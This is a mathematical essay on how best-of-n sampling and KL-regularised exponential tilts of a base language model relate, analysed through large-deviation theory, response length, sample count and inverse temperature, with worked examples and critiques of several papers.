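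There is good reason to doubt that trained policies match the variational optimum. That optimum is taken over all distributions, but training can reach only policies that the network can represent and the optimiser can find. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* notes that common algorithms optimise only approximations to the penalised reward. Dymetman argues that strong optimisation for pass/fail rewards tends to concentrate a policy on a few correct answers, because a language model can easily memorise one answer but has difficulty reproducing the base model's proportions across all correct answers.

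He illustrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. The base model passes about 35% of the time, so conditioning on a pass would require a KL divergence of only 1.05 nats from the base model and would keep all nine passing sequences. The policy he trained chose each token based only on the one before it. At λ = 5 it put 97% of its probability on three sequences, and at λ = 10 it put 97% on one.

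The limited policy class explains part of the collapse. But when Dymetman used a policy class that could represent the conditioned distribution exactly, gradient descent from the base model still collapsed at large λ.

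## Response length as the large parameter

A 300-token response is one draw from the base model's distribution over responses, but the model samples 300 tokens to produce it. If the reward is a sum of contributions from those tokens, a high score at one can offset a low score at another, as the Gibbs conditioning principle requires. The two papers that prove best-of-n and the tilt asymptotically equivalent treat length as the large parameter and let the total KL budget grow in proportion to it. If the budget stays at a few nats as length grows, the central limit theorem applies instead of large-deviation asymptotics.

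### Independent tokens and summed rewards

Yang and colleagues treat a response as m independent draws from one distribution over a finite vocabulary. The reward is a sum of token scores,

r(y) = s(y₁) + … + s(y_m),

and no two tokens have the same score. (They write each score as the log-probability of the token under a second distribution, but adding a constant puts any bounded scores into that form.)

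The first step is exact at every length. Because exp(λ·r) is a product over tokens, the tilted distribution of the whole response consists of m independent copies of one tilted token distribution, with the same λ at every position. Each token uses δ nats of KL, so the whole response uses mδ. The paper's running example has three possible tokens with base probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the first has the highest score. At δ = 0.11, the tilt raises the first token's frequency from 20% to about 39%.

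Responses from the tilted policy satisfy a large-deviation principle. The probability that a response of m tokens has an average reward per token near t shrinks roughly as exp(−m·J(t)), where J(t) is the single-token KL divergence of the tilt with mean reward t from the tilt in use. J is zero only at the policy's mean, so nearly all long responses earn almost the same reward per token. The proof applies Sanov's theorem to the token frequencies, which determine a summed reward.

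The last step brings in best-of-n with n = exp(mδ). By Sanov's theorem, the base model produces given token frequencies with probability about exp(−m·D), where D is their KL divergence from the usual ones. With exp(mδ) draws, a developer can therefore expect to see patterns with D below δ and almost none beyond. The winner has the best-scoring pattern within that range, which is the tilt's. So the two policies earn the same reward per token in the limit. A policy within the budget has a KL divergence from the tilt of at most λ times its shortfall in reward, and this gives the theorem:

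(1/m) · D(best-of-n ‖ tilt) → 0 as m → ∞.

Best-of-n doesn't produce independent tokens, even when the base model does. In a two-token example with n = 2, Yang and colleagues find that the top-scoring token fills both positions in 7.8% of responses. If the tokens were independent and had the same frequencies, it would fill both positions in 11.2% of responses.

### Memory between tokens

Balasundaram and Rameshwar replace independent tokens with a Markov chain. Its state can be a window of recent tokens, and the reward is the sum of the scores r_ab for each move from state a to state b. The chain must be able to reach any state from any other, not cycle with a fixed period, and start from its long-run distribution.

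If P_ab is the base model's probability of moving from a to b, define a matrix with entries

G_ab = P_ab · exp(λ·r_ab).

Multiplying m copies of G sums over all m-step paths, each weighted by its probability and by exp(λ·reward), and this sum gives the normalising constant Z(λ). By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, G has one positive eigenvalue ρ(λ) that is larger in absolute value than all the others, so ln Z(λ) is close to m·ln ρ(λ) for long sequences. ln ρ(λ) replaces the cumulant generating function. Its slope is the mean reward per step under the tilt, and the KL per step is that slope times λ, minus ln ρ(λ).

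The exact tilt at finite length is also a Markov chain, but its probabilities depend on the position t:

p⁽ᵗ⁾_ab = G_ab · h⁽ᵗ⁾_b / h⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾_a,

where h⁽ᵗ⁾_b adds up the weighted paths over the m − t steps that remain after reaching b. The tilted policy thus favours a move both for its own score and for the scores it makes available later. With independent tokens only the first of these matters. Far from the end of the response the probabilities settle to G_ab·h_b / (ρ·h_a), where h is the eigenvector that belongs to ρ. Balasundaram and Rameshwar then prove the same per-token equivalence, again with n = exp(mδ).

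Memory can make a response much shorter for statistical purposes. Take a chain with two states that repeats its last state with probability 0.9 and scores +1 in one state and −1 in the other. Its Perron eigenvalue is

ρ(λ) = 0.9·cosh λ + √(0.81·cosh²λ − 0.8),

and the second derivative of ln ρ at zero is 9, so over a long response the variance of the total reward is nine times what independent tokens would give. An average over 300 such tokens fluctuates as much as an average over 33 independent ones.

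The extension's assumptions also don't fully match a language model. The theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other, but responses end, and a chain that cannot leave its end state violates this requirement. A response also starts from a particular prompt rather than a long-run distribution, and the limit takes hold only once the influence of the starting state has faded. With a vocabulary of 50,000, even a two-token window has 2.5 billion states. In a model that reads its whole context at every step, the influence of the starting state may last for the entire response. Balasundaram and Rameshwar list weaker conditions on memory as future work.

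### How many samples a fixed budget per token requires

In the three-token example δ is 0.11 and the response has ten tokens, so n = exp(1.1), or about 3. If δ stays the same while responses get longer, n soon becomes impossible:

| Tokens | n at 0.11 nats per token | n at 0.01 nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 60,000 | 2.7 |
| 300 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 20 |
| 500 | 8 × 10²³ | 148 |
| 3,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴³ | 10¹³ |

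At 0.11 nats per token, the theorem requires exp(11) samples for a 100-token response, which is about the 60,000 that Gao, Schulman and Hilton used. For a 500-token response it requires exp(55), or about 7.7 × 10^23.

The obstacle is the number of whole responses that must be sampled. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) derives the same exponential growth for additive rewards. To gain ε per token over the average, best-of-n on whole m-token responses needs a number of samples exponential in m·ε². Choosing the best of a few candidates at each token avoids this exponential growth. Best-of-2 at every position uses up to 0.19 nats per token, so a 500-token response could reach 97 nats after 1,000 token draws. But this works only if single tokens have their own scores, in which case best-of-n on whole responses is unnecessary.

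The ten-token case also supports the theorem less than it first appears to. Yang and colleagues call the token frequencies of best-of-3 "remarkably close" to the tilt's, but by the exact formula best-of-3 uses at most 0.43 of the 1.1 nats allowed by the rule n = exp(Δ). That is too little to raise the top token's average frequency above 33%, compared with 39% under the tilt. A normal approximation puts the best-of-3 frequency at about 29%, roughly halfway between the base model and the tilt.

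### What a per-token limit leaves open

Yang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the two policies, divided by the response length m, tends to zero. In places they write that the divergence itself tends to zero, but their theorem would allow a total divergence of √m, which is about 22 nats at 500 tokens.

When rewards are normal, the actual gap is much smaller than the theorem implies. With 500 tokens and a budget of 55 nats, best-of-n with exp(55) samples is about 1.7 nats from the tilt. The gap grows only like half the logarithm of the budget, but it still increases with length.

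Some differences between the policies are far larger than 1.7 nats suggests. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the unusual rewards of best-of-n follow the same rate function as those of the tilt. A short calculation refutes this. For best-of-n to earn less than t per token, all n draws must do so. If I(t) is the rate function of the base model's average token score and t lies between the base model's mean and the tilt's, about n·exp(−m·I(t)) = exp(m·(δ − I(t))) of the draws would normally exceed t. The probability that none does is roughly

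exp( −exp( m·(δ − I(t)) ) ),

which shrinks faster than any rate function can describe. The tilt falls below t with ordinary exponential probability. In the 500-token example with normal rewards, the tilt scores at least one standard deviation below its own mean in 16% of responses. For best-of-n, the probability of a score that low is about exp(−900). A developer who cares about the worst responses would find the two policies very different, despite their equivalence per token.

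### A fixed budget and a growing response

Both theorems hold δ constant, so none of this applies to a policy that is 3 nats from the base model regardless of how long its responses are.

Suppose the token scores are independent with variance σ². For small λ, the tilt uses about λ²σ²/2 nats per token and raises the mean score by about λσ². Setting the KL equal to Δ/m gives

λ = √(2Δ/m) / σ,

so the mean reward per token rises by σ·√(2Δ/m). Over the whole response that adds up to σ·√m·√(2Δ). The standard deviation of the total reward under the base model is σ·√m, and dividing by it leaves √(2Δ). The tilt's mean reward is therefore about √(2Δ) standard deviations above the base model's at any great length. For 3 nats this is 2.45, at 300 tokens or at 300,000.

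A fixed number of standard deviations is the scale of the central limit theorem. A large deviation keeps the gain per token fixed, and the number of standard deviations then grows like √m. (Budgets that grow more slowly than length fall in between, and probabilists call the resulting theory moderate deviations.)

The following example shows the approach to the central-limit value. Each token independently earns a point with probability 1/20, and the tilt has a total budget of 3 nats.

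| Tokens | Mean points, base model | Mean points, tilt | Points per 100 tokens, tilt | Standard deviations above the base mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | 25 | 8.4 | 2.67 |
| 3,000 | 150 | 180 | 6.0 | 2.52 |
| 30,000 | 1,500 | 1,593 | 5.3 | 2.47 |

As responses get longer, the change per token shrinks toward zero, while the change in standard deviations approaches 2.45. Length does make the normal approximation more accurate when the reward is additive and dependence between tokens is weak, so the running example with normal rewards describes longer responses better.

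Longer responses don't make the large-deviation estimates more accurate. When rewards are normally distributed, the errors for a total over 30,000 tokens are the same as those found earlier for a single term. Cramér's estimate is still seven times too high, and best-of-53 is still about 0.4 nats from the tilt.

At a fixed KL budget, divergence per token also becomes less useful for distinguishing policies as responses get longer. With normal rewards, the base model itself is 3 nats from the tilt. Dividing by the response length m gives 0.01 nats per token at 300 tokens and 0.0001 at 30,000, so the base model passes the same test that best-of-n passes in the theorem.

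### Dependence between tokens that length does not remove

The same change of scale affects the internal structure of a high-scoring response. If we truncate the base model to responses with a high total reward and treat the tokens as the independent draws, Balsubramani's identity splits the rarity of such responses into the marginal rate and the total correlation, which here measures the dependence between tokens. In the large-deviation regime, this dependence becomes a negligible share of the rarity.

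Balsubramani's Proposition 4.4 covers the other regime, in which the threshold stays a fixed number z of standard deviations above the mean while the number of draws grows. Write M(z) for the average of a standard normal variable over the part above z. As m → ∞,

- the rarity tends to −ln P(Z > z), where Z is standard normal;
- the marginal rate, added up over all tokens, tends to M(z)²/2;
- the dependence tends to the difference between them.

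The share of the rarity due to dependence therefore approaches a limit determined only by the event's probability. The vocabulary, token probabilities and scores do not affect this limit, as long as the vocabulary is finite and the scores vary.

| Probability of the event | Rarity, nats | Marginal rate, nats | Dependence, nats | Share that is dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
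| e⁻³, about 1/20 | 3.00 | 2.13 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| e⁻¹⁰, about 1/22,000 | 10.00 | 8.59 | 1.41 | 0.14 |

In a long response from the best 5%, any two tokens are almost independent, and each follows a slightly tilted distribution. Yet a policy that drew every token independently from those distributions would still be 0.87 nats from the base model truncated to the best 5%, however long the responses are. Most of the dependence this policy misses is in the total reward. With independent tokens, the total can vary in both directions and fall below the threshold, which truncation rules out.

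The limiting curve is not an upper bound on the dependence share at small sizes. In Balsubramani's example with seven draws and an event of probability 0.515, the dependence share is 0.600 and the curve gives 0.549.

### Whether log-probability concentrates in language models

The assumptions about tokens are partly testable. For independent tokens, −(1/m)·ln p(y) approaches the entropy of one token as the response length m grows. This is the asymptotic equipartition property, a standard result in information theory, and it means that almost all long responses have nearly the same log-probability per token. In Yang and colleagues' setting the reward is a log-probability, so this concentration would be relevant to the reward too.

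Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a version for language models without assuming independence or stationarity. As a response gets longer, its negative log-probability per token converges to the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions, each conditioned on the text so far. The proof requires a lower bound on the nonzero token probabilities, for which they suggest 10⁻¹⁰.

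The average entropy is random because it depends on which response the model writes. A poem and a list of dates can have different averages and both satisfy the theorem. The classical property gives a single constant, and in the two equivalence papers, long responses from a given policy likewise all approach the same reward per token. If different kinds of response keep different averages at every length, a policy can change its average by choosing a different kind, and the KL required doesn't grow with m.

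Mudireddy and colleagues sampled long texts from GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B and compared the two averages as the text grew. The averages stayed within two of the paper's estimated standard deviations of each other. Texts from other sources did not show this agreement. A magazine article and a text by another model were much less probable under Llama than its entropies implied, while excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* were more probable, apparently because Llama had memorised them.

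This is good evidence for concentration per token, but a KL budget of a few nats per response is a much finer scale. If the surprise of each token, −ln of its probability, has a standard deviation of 1 nat around its expected value, the average over 500 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.045 nats and the total has one of 22 nats. Two responses can therefore have nearly the same average log-probability per token and still differ in total log-probability by many times the developer's budget.

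Stationarity is a less plausible assumption. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, state that text generation by language models is neither stationary nor ergodic. They measured the branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token, which can be read as the number of plausible next tokens. For Llama-2 and Llama-3 models on tasks from exam questions to story writing, it usually fell as the response went on. Instruction-tuned models had branching factors two to five times lower than the untuned versions, and at the first positions tuning could reduce the factor from 12 to 1.2.

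They also confirmed on Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the spread of log-probability per token shrinks quickly with length. This is compatible with falling entropy, since an average can settle down even if its terms change with position. But as entropy falls, later tokens have less room to vary, and a reward can vary only where the text does. Variation would keep accumulating more slowly if entropy levelled off above zero, but if entropy kept falling towards zero, the total variance might stay finite, as in Cator and Ferrari's counterexample. Yang, Li and Holtzman could raise the branching factor again by inserting unexpected text, so the decline is not inevitable.

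Their treatment of endings points to a more basic difficulty with letting m go to infinity. They pad shorter responses with end markers so that every response has the same length N, and the model produces these markers with certainty. If a model finishes its answer after 300 tokens, raising N to a million adds 999,700 markers with no entropy and no effect on the reward. Making the answer itself longer requires a different task or model, which also changes the base distribution and the reward.

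### Whether rewards add up over tokens

Some rewards fit the assumption. Balasundaram and Rameshwar mention repetition penalties and the control of attributes such as style, where methods often score text token by token. A penalty for each immediately repeated word is exactly a sum over adjacent pairs of words. A trained reward model gives a whole response one score, and neither Balasundaram and Rameshwar nor Yang and colleagues test whether such scores behave like a sum.

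In one sense every reward does. Let V_t be the expected reward after the first t tokens, if the base model writes the rest. Then

r(y) = V₀ + (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_m − V_{m−1}),

and under the base model these increments are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the reward. The assumption that matters is that many increments contribute comparable amounts and that the total variance keeps growing with length. With independent tokens and summed scores, each increment has the same variance σ², and the total is mσ².

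A pass/fail reward cannot satisfy this condition. Its variance is at most 1/4, whether the solution has 300 tokens or 30,000. It is also always 0 or 1, so its distribution never approaches a normal one, however many steps influence the outcome. Reward models that score on a fixed scale also have bounded variance, although their scores might still be close to normal if they combine many small judgements. When one unsafe sentence can ruin a response, or a good opening can decide its score, most of the variance comes from a few increments.

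A developer could test whether length is a large parameter for a given reward by comparing the reward's variance across responses to one prompt at two lengths. If the reward is a sum of weakly dependent parts, its variance should be about ten times larger at 3,000 tokens than at 300. If the variance is the same at both lengths, length is not a large parameter for that reward. For a finer test, the developer could stop a response at several points, sample continuations from each, and estimate how much the expected reward changes from one point to the next.

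### The budget per token that would be enough

For additive rewards, the large-deviation regime applies again if the budget per token stays constant as responses lengthen. The per-token budget needed at a given length depends on how much error a developer accepts. One measure is the dependence share from Balsubramani's limit, which, for normal rewards, falls to 10% when the event is about 17 nats rare and to 5% at about 43 nats.

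| Tokens | Nats per token for a 10% share | Nats per token for a 5% share |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.057 | 0.14 |
| 3,000 | 0.0057 | 0.014 |
| 6,500 | 0.0026 | 0.0066 |

At the running example's 0.01 nats per token, a response needs about 1,700 tokens to meet the looser standard and 4,300 to meet the stricter one. The developer's 300-token responses meet neither. Best-of-n on whole responses is also impractical for meeting even the looser standard, since 17 nats corresponds to about 24 million samples under the rule n = exp(Δ).

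Long reasoning traces can accumulate a large KL divergence from the base model. The hybrid policy that Zhang, Lu and colleagues built from token swaps is at least 172 nats from its base model over about 6,200 tokens, or 0.028 nats per token. But its reward is pass/fail, which limits the KL divergence of the optimal tilt to −ln a nats, where a is the base model's pass rate. That limit is 2.3 nats for a problem the base model solves one time in ten, and 13.8 nats for one it solves once in a million attempts. Most of the 172 nats therefore cannot come from an optimal tilt towards correct answers, and a theorem about that tilt does not explain them.

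## Sample count and inverse temperature as the large parameter

A developer can generate 1,000 responses from a policy that is 3 nats from the base model while keeping the KL budget at 3 nats per response. Sample count can therefore go to infinity, unlike response length. If the developer judges the 1,000 responses by their average reward, large-deviation theorems are very accurate, but they describe the batch rather than a single response. In best-of-n sampling, the developer keeps one response, and increasing n does not bring that response's distribution closer to an exponential tilt of the base model.

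### Many responses judged by their average reward

KL divergence adds up over independent responses, so 1,000 responses at 3 nats each are 3,000 nats from 1,000 responses of the base model. With normal rewards, consider how likely the base model is to produce a batch that averages at least 2.45, the mean of the 3-nat tilt. The large-deviation estimate of the rarity is 3,000 nats, and the true value is 3,005.3. For a single response the estimate was 3 nats against a true 4.94, so the relative error falls from 39% to 0.2%. (The estimated probability of the batch is still about 190 times too high, because of the prefactor.)

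By the Chernoff bound, the true rarity is never below the estimate. Yu gives a proof, credited to Csiszár, that the same holds for any condition that confines the batch's observed frequencies to a convex set of distributions (one that contains every mixture of its members).

Gibbs conditioning works just as well at this size. *A Gibbs Conditional theorem under extreme deviation* (2016) states the principle for an average that equals a given value exactly, and with normal rewards this version is easy to compute. If 1,000 responses average exactly 2.45, the joint distribution of k of them differs from k independent draws from the tilt by

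½ · [ −ln(1 − k/1000) − k/1000 ] nats.

This is 0.00003 nats for ten responses and 0.10 nats for 500. It is almost 3 nats for 999, because those responses nearly determine the last one. *A Maxwell principle for generalized Orlicz balls* (2020) gives a general quantitative version in total variation distance.

An auditor could use batch results of this kind to tell whether the tilt or the base model wrote a set of responses, but a single response may provide very little evidence. For a response drawn from the tilt, the log-likelihood ratio ln[q(y)/p(y)] averages 3 nats with a standard deviation of 2.45, and about 11% of the tilt's responses are more probable under the base model. Over 1,000 responses, the total averages 3,000 nats with a standard deviation of 77, so the auditor can be certain which model wrote them.

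The excess reward in a batch may fall on a single draw instead of spreading evenly, which probabilists call condensation. Cator and Ferrari note that this can happen when the rewards have such heavy tails that exp(λr) has an infinite mean for every positive λ. A batch of 1,000 responses with a high average reward would then consist of one response with an extraordinarily high reward and 999 that look like ordinary responses from the base model.

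### Best-of-n and the tilt at the same KL

Best-of-n also uses many draws, but it selects on the score of one response. Let F(r) be the probability that a response from the base model scores at most r. If rewards never tie, best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response with reward r by

n · F(r)ⁿ⁻¹,

because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. The tilt multiplies it by exp(λr)/Z(λ). The first factor depends only on the response's rank among the base model's responses, while the second depends on the size of its reward. A developer who doubled every reward above the median would leave best-of-n unchanged and get a different tilt.

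The two factors can agree at every reward only if ln F(r) is a straight line. Balasundaram and Rameshwar use this to settle when the two policies coincide for a single draw. With n at least 2 and no ties, they are identical if and only if

F(r) = exp( λ(r − b) / (n − 1) ) for r ≤ b, and F(r) = 1 above b.

In other words, rewards have a maximum b, and the distance below b follows an exponential distribution with mean (n − 1)/λ. A reward distribution of this shape works for every n, since a larger n corresponds to a larger λ.

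It follows that best-of-n is always the exact tilt for some reward. For any continuous F, ln F(r) has the required shape, so best-of-n maximises the expected logarithm of a response's percentile rank for the KL it uses, with λ = n − 1. Its performance on the original reward depends on how close that reward is to a linear function of ln F over the range where the two policies put most of their probability.

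For normal rewards the match is poor at both ends. A KL of 3 nats corresponds to n of about 54. At a reward of 1, the 3-nat tilt multiplies the base probability by 0.58 and best-of-54 multiplies it by 0.006. At a reward of 2 the order reverses, with factors of 6.7 and 16. At a reward of 4, the tilt multiplies by about 900, but best-of-54 can never multiply anything by more than 54. So best-of-n almost eliminates ordinary responses and gives too little weight to exceptional ones. Its mean reward is 2.28 against the tilt's 2.45. Multiplying the shortfall by λ, as the single-response identity allows, gives a gap of about 0.42 nats. ("Gap" here always means the KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilt that uses the same KL.)

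Other reward distributions give very different answers at the same 3 nats:

| Shape of the rewards | λ × standard deviation | Gain of the tilt, in standard deviations | Gain of best-of-n | Gap, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, below a maximum | 52.6 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Uniform | 15.8 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.0002 |
| Normal | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.28 | 0.42 |
| Exponential, above a minimum | 0.83 | 4.75 | 3.57 | 0.98 |

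The gap grows as the upper tail gets longer. When rewards bunch up near a ceiling, the best response in 50 scores almost the same as the best in 500, so selecting by rank alone loses little. With a longer tail, the best in 500 scores much higher, and best-of-54 cannot favour it strongly enough. Best-of-n is exactly optimal for only one shape of reward distribution, and for that shape no KL budget could raise the mean reward by more than one standard deviation.

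When rewards are normally distributed, the gap grows with n, from 0.11 nats for best-of-4 to 0.29 for best-of-16 and 0.67 for best-of-1,000. It shrinks as a share of the KL used, but only from 18% to 11%.

A small example in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows how rank can mislead. The three possible responses have base probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The middle response is far above the worst in rank but only slightly above it in reward. Best-of-5 produces the middle response 54% of the time, while the tilt with the same KL produces it 18% of the time and puts most of its extra probability on the best response. Best-of-5 has a KL of 0.60 nats, and its gap is 0.32 nats, more than half of that KL. By n = 50 the gap falls to 0.06 nats, because best-of-50 produces the best response 92% of the time, which leaves little room for the two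 distributions to differ.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar's condition rules out ties, but the policies can also agree when rewards are tied. With pass/fail rewards, best-of-n with random tie-breaking and the tilt both change only the probability of a pass, so for any n some λ gives exactly the same policy.

### Random distributions and vocabulary size

Yang and colleagues ran simulations in which they drew both the base distribution and the reward at random. The gap stayed below 0.5 nats with fewer than ten symbols. With more than 1,000 symbols, it was at most 0.01 nats, far smaller than the normal example would suggest. They called this close agreement striking and left it for others to explain.

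A large number of possible responses cannot explain it by itself. If 100,000 equally likely responses had normally distributed rewards, best-of-54 would still be about 0.42 nats from the tilt. The shape of the reward distribution is a more likely explanation. Yang and colleagues write rewards as log-probabilities under a second distribution, so the shape depends on how they drew that distribution, which the paper does not describe. A common method is to draw a uniform random number for every symbol and divide each by the total. The logarithm of a uniform random number is the negative of an exponential variable, so this method produces rewards with exactly the shape that Balasundaram and Rameshwar's theorem requires.

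Another common recipe makes every distribution over the symbols equally likely. With many symbols, it would give a gap of about 0.25 nats at a budget of 3 nats, far outside the reported range. So the simulations probably used something close to the first recipe, and the 0.01 probably reflects that choice. There is no reason to expect the same figure for a trained reward model.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar looked at the effect of size separately. They took d equally likely symbols, numbered 1 to d, with a reward proportional to the logarithm of i/d for symbol i. This is a discrete version of the shape that makes the gap zero. For n of at least 4 they proved that the remaining gap is

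n / (8(n − 2)d²),

plus terms of order 1/d³. For n = 10 the main term is about 0.0016 nats with ten symbols and 0.000016 with a hundred. They call d the vocabulary size, but in this result a whole response is a single symbol, so for a language model d would be the number of possible responses. That number is enormous, and the error from discreteness is negligible. The error from the shape of the rewards does not depend on d, and the theorem removes it by choosing the reward that has none.

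Real reward scores could have any of the shapes in the table, and the shape may vary by prompt. For moderate budgets, a developer can check this with little compute by scoring a few thousand base-model responses to one prompt, sorting them, and plotting ln F(r) against r. If the points lie near a straight line over the top few per cent, best-of-n is close to the tilt for that prompt. If the curve flattens towards the top, as it does for normal rewards, the tilt would favour the very best responses more strongly than best-of-n does.

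### Many candidates and a soft choice

Sample count can be the large parameter for one response if the developer changes how the winner is chosen. In soft best-of-n, whose random choice weights each candidate by exp(λr), the returned response approaches the tilt as n grows with λ fixed, whatever the shape of the rewards, provided exp(λr) has finite variance. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the remaining divergence:

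D(tilt ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ ln(1 + V/n),

where V is the variance of exp(λr) under the base model divided by its squared mean.

By the law of large numbers, the average of exp(λr) over the candidates is close to its expected value Z(λ) when n is large. The random choice then selects each response with nearly its probability under the tilt. Large-deviation theory isn't needed here because no rare event is involved.

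Convergence may take many candidates. For normal rewards V = exp(2Δ) − 1, which is about 402 at a budget of 3 nats.

| Candidates | Upper bound on the divergence, nats |
|---|---|
| 54 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 |
| 40,000 | 0.01 |

Ordinary best-of-n needs roughly exp(Δ + 1) candidates to reach a KL divergence of Δ nats, but this bound becomes small only when n is well above exp(2Δ). At Δ = 10, exp(2Δ) is nearly half a billion.

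The bound may be pessimistic. The paper argues that a divergence of order 1/n is the best possible in general, but its own method converges faster in a simple case. For two equally likely responses with rewards of 0 and 1, and λ = 1, the exact divergence is 0.030 nats with two candidates, 0.0066 with four and 0.0015 with eight. Each doubling of n divides the divergence by more than four, which suggests a rate of 1/n². The upper bound still holds, so 40,000 candidates are enough in the normal example, though fewer might also be enough.

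Aminian and colleagues arrange four policies as the corners of a square. Soft best-of-n approaches the tilt as n goes to infinity with λ fixed, and approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ goes to infinity with n fixed. Taking the other limit from either of these gives a policy that produces only the highest-reward responses. Ordinary best-of-n is already the infinite-λ limit, so it moves towards this maximiser as n grows, and there is no reason to expect it to settle at a tilt with finite λ along the way.

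### When inverse temperature is large

The limit λ → ∞ requires no repeated draws. As λ grows, the responses with the highest reward, r_max, dominate the sum that defines Z(λ), so (1/λ)·ln Z(λ) tends to r_max. This is the Laplace principle. If the set of responses is finite and p(best) is the base model's total probability of producing a response with that reward, the error has a simple bound:

r_max − [−ln p(best)] / λ ≤ (1/λ) · ln Z(λ) ≤ r_max.

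The lower bound comes from keeping only the best responses in the sum, and the upper bound from replacing every reward by r_max.

Whether λ is large depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by 100 and dividing λ by 100 leaves the policy unchanged. The product of λ and the reward's standard deviation σ does not depend on that scale. For normal rewards, λσ equals √(2Δ), which is 2.45 at 3 nats, 4.47 at 10 and 14.1 at 100. For small λ, the same relation holds approximately for any distribution with finite variance whose Z(λ) is finite near zero.

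At 3 nats the relation can already be far off for other shapes (see the table of shapes). Aminian and colleagues assume rewards that are uniform between 0 and 1 under the base model. A 3-nat tilt then has λ = 54.6 and a mean reward of 0.982, which is close to the maximum. The policy is still spread over a large set of responses, because about one in 20 of the base model's responses scores above 0.95. A policy can get close to the maximum reward with little KL divergence whenever the base model often comes close to it, as can happen with bounded rewards.

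As the inverse temperature goes to infinity, the tilted model becomes the base model conditioned on the best responses, and its KL divergence from the base model is −ln p(best) nats. Yu obtains the same number as the rate function at the largest possible reward. It was 3 nats in the earlier pass/fail example, but it can be hundreds when only one response has the top score.

As a rough illustration, if 300-token responses have one nat of entropy per token and are all equally likely, there are e³⁰⁰ of them. If each has an independent reward drawn from a standard normal distribution, the highest is about √600, or 24.5 standard deviations above the mean. A policy that always produces that response is 300 nats from the base model. The 3-nat tilt has a mean reward of 2.45, a tenth of the maximum, and its λ would have to be about ten times larger before it concentrated on a handful of top responses.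 At λ = 2.45, (1/λ)·ln Z(λ) is only 1.22, so the Laplace limit of 24.5 is not a useful approximation for this policy.

Developers usually try to stay away from the limit. In *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026) study how to sample answers that an automatic checker will accept. They point out that maximising the chance of success alone puts all the probability on the highest-scoring sequences, which removes diversity and exploits any mistakes in the checker. They therefore require a minimum entropy and a minimum plausibility under the base model. The optimal policy then combines a reward tilt with a sampling temperature T, which raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1/T.

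Applying a sampling temperature T to whole responses is an exponential tilt in which the reward is the response's log-probability, ln p(y), and λ = 1/T − 1. In the earlier 500-token example, total log-probability had a standard deviation σ of about 22 nats. Lowering T from 1 to 0.9 gives a λ of only 0.11, but λσ is about 2.45, which puts the policy about 3 nats from the base model if log-probabilities are roughly normal. A uniform reward needs λ = 54.6 to use the same KL budget. Language models normally apply temperature to one token at a time, which Papagiannis and colleagues show approximates the whole-response tilt when the candidate tokens at each step lead to similar continuations.

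## The prefactor: Bahadur–Rao corrections at a few nats

The product of λ and the spread of the rewards also controls how far a large-deviation estimate is from the true probability. For normal rewards at 3 nats, about one base-model response in 140 reaches the tilt's average reward, but the estimate from the rate alone is one in 20. Bahadur and Rao derived the missing factor in 1960, and including it changes the estimate to one in 123. Their theorem concerns long sums, but each step of the derivation also makes sense for a single response.

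### Computing a base-model probability under the tilt

Write R for the total reward of a response, and choose the λ whose tilt has mean reward t. The KL divergence of that tilt from the base model is Δ = λt − ln Z(λ). The tilt multiplies the probability of each response by exp(λR)/Z(λ), so we can recover a base-model probability by averaging over the tilt and dividing by that factor:

P(R ≥ t) = e^−Δ · E_tilt[ exp(−λ(R − t)), counting only responses with R ≥ t ].

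This is exact for any number of tokens. Cramér's estimate keeps e^−Δ but replaces the expectation with 1, which is always too high because many responses sampled from the tilted distribution miss the threshold and contribute nothing, and the rest get less weight the further they exceed it.

The Bahadur–Rao formula approximates the expectation in two steps. The first treats the reward under the tilt as normal, with mean t and standard deviation σ. The expectation is then

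exp(u²/2) · Q(u), where u = λσ

and Q(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds u. The second step assumes that u is large. The weight exp(−λ(R − t)) then falls almost to zero before the bell curve has dropped noticeably from its peak, so we can hold the density at its peak value of 1/(σ√(2π)). The weight itself integrates to 1/λ, which gives

P(R ≥ t) ≈ e^−Δ / (λσ√(2π)).

In nats, the correction adds ln(λσ√(2π)) to the rarity of the event.

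Here σ is the standard deviation under the tilt, whereas the previous section multiplied λ by the standard deviation under the base model. The two standard deviations are equal for normal rewards but can differ greatly for others. For example, suppose the reward's distance below its maximum follows an exponential distribution. At a 3-nat tilt, λ times the base-model standard deviation is 52.6, but λσ is only 0.98, because the tilt concentrates nearly all responses near the maximum.

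The formula does not include the number of tokens, although the usual statement of the theorem does, because a sum of m independent terms has σ = σ₁√m, where σ₁ is the value for one term. The probability is then about exp(−mI)/(λσ₁√(2πm)). Joutard (2012), in *Strong large deviations for arbitrary sequences of random variables*, gives the full expansion, which multiplies this by a series in powers of 1/m. If the budget per token stays fixed, λ stays fixed and λσ grows like √m. At a fixed 3 nats per response, the central-limit scale applies again and λσ stays near 2.45. A single normal reward with a threshold 14 standard deviations above the mean has λσ = 14 without any summing. A long sum does help with the first step, because it brings the tilted total closer to normal.

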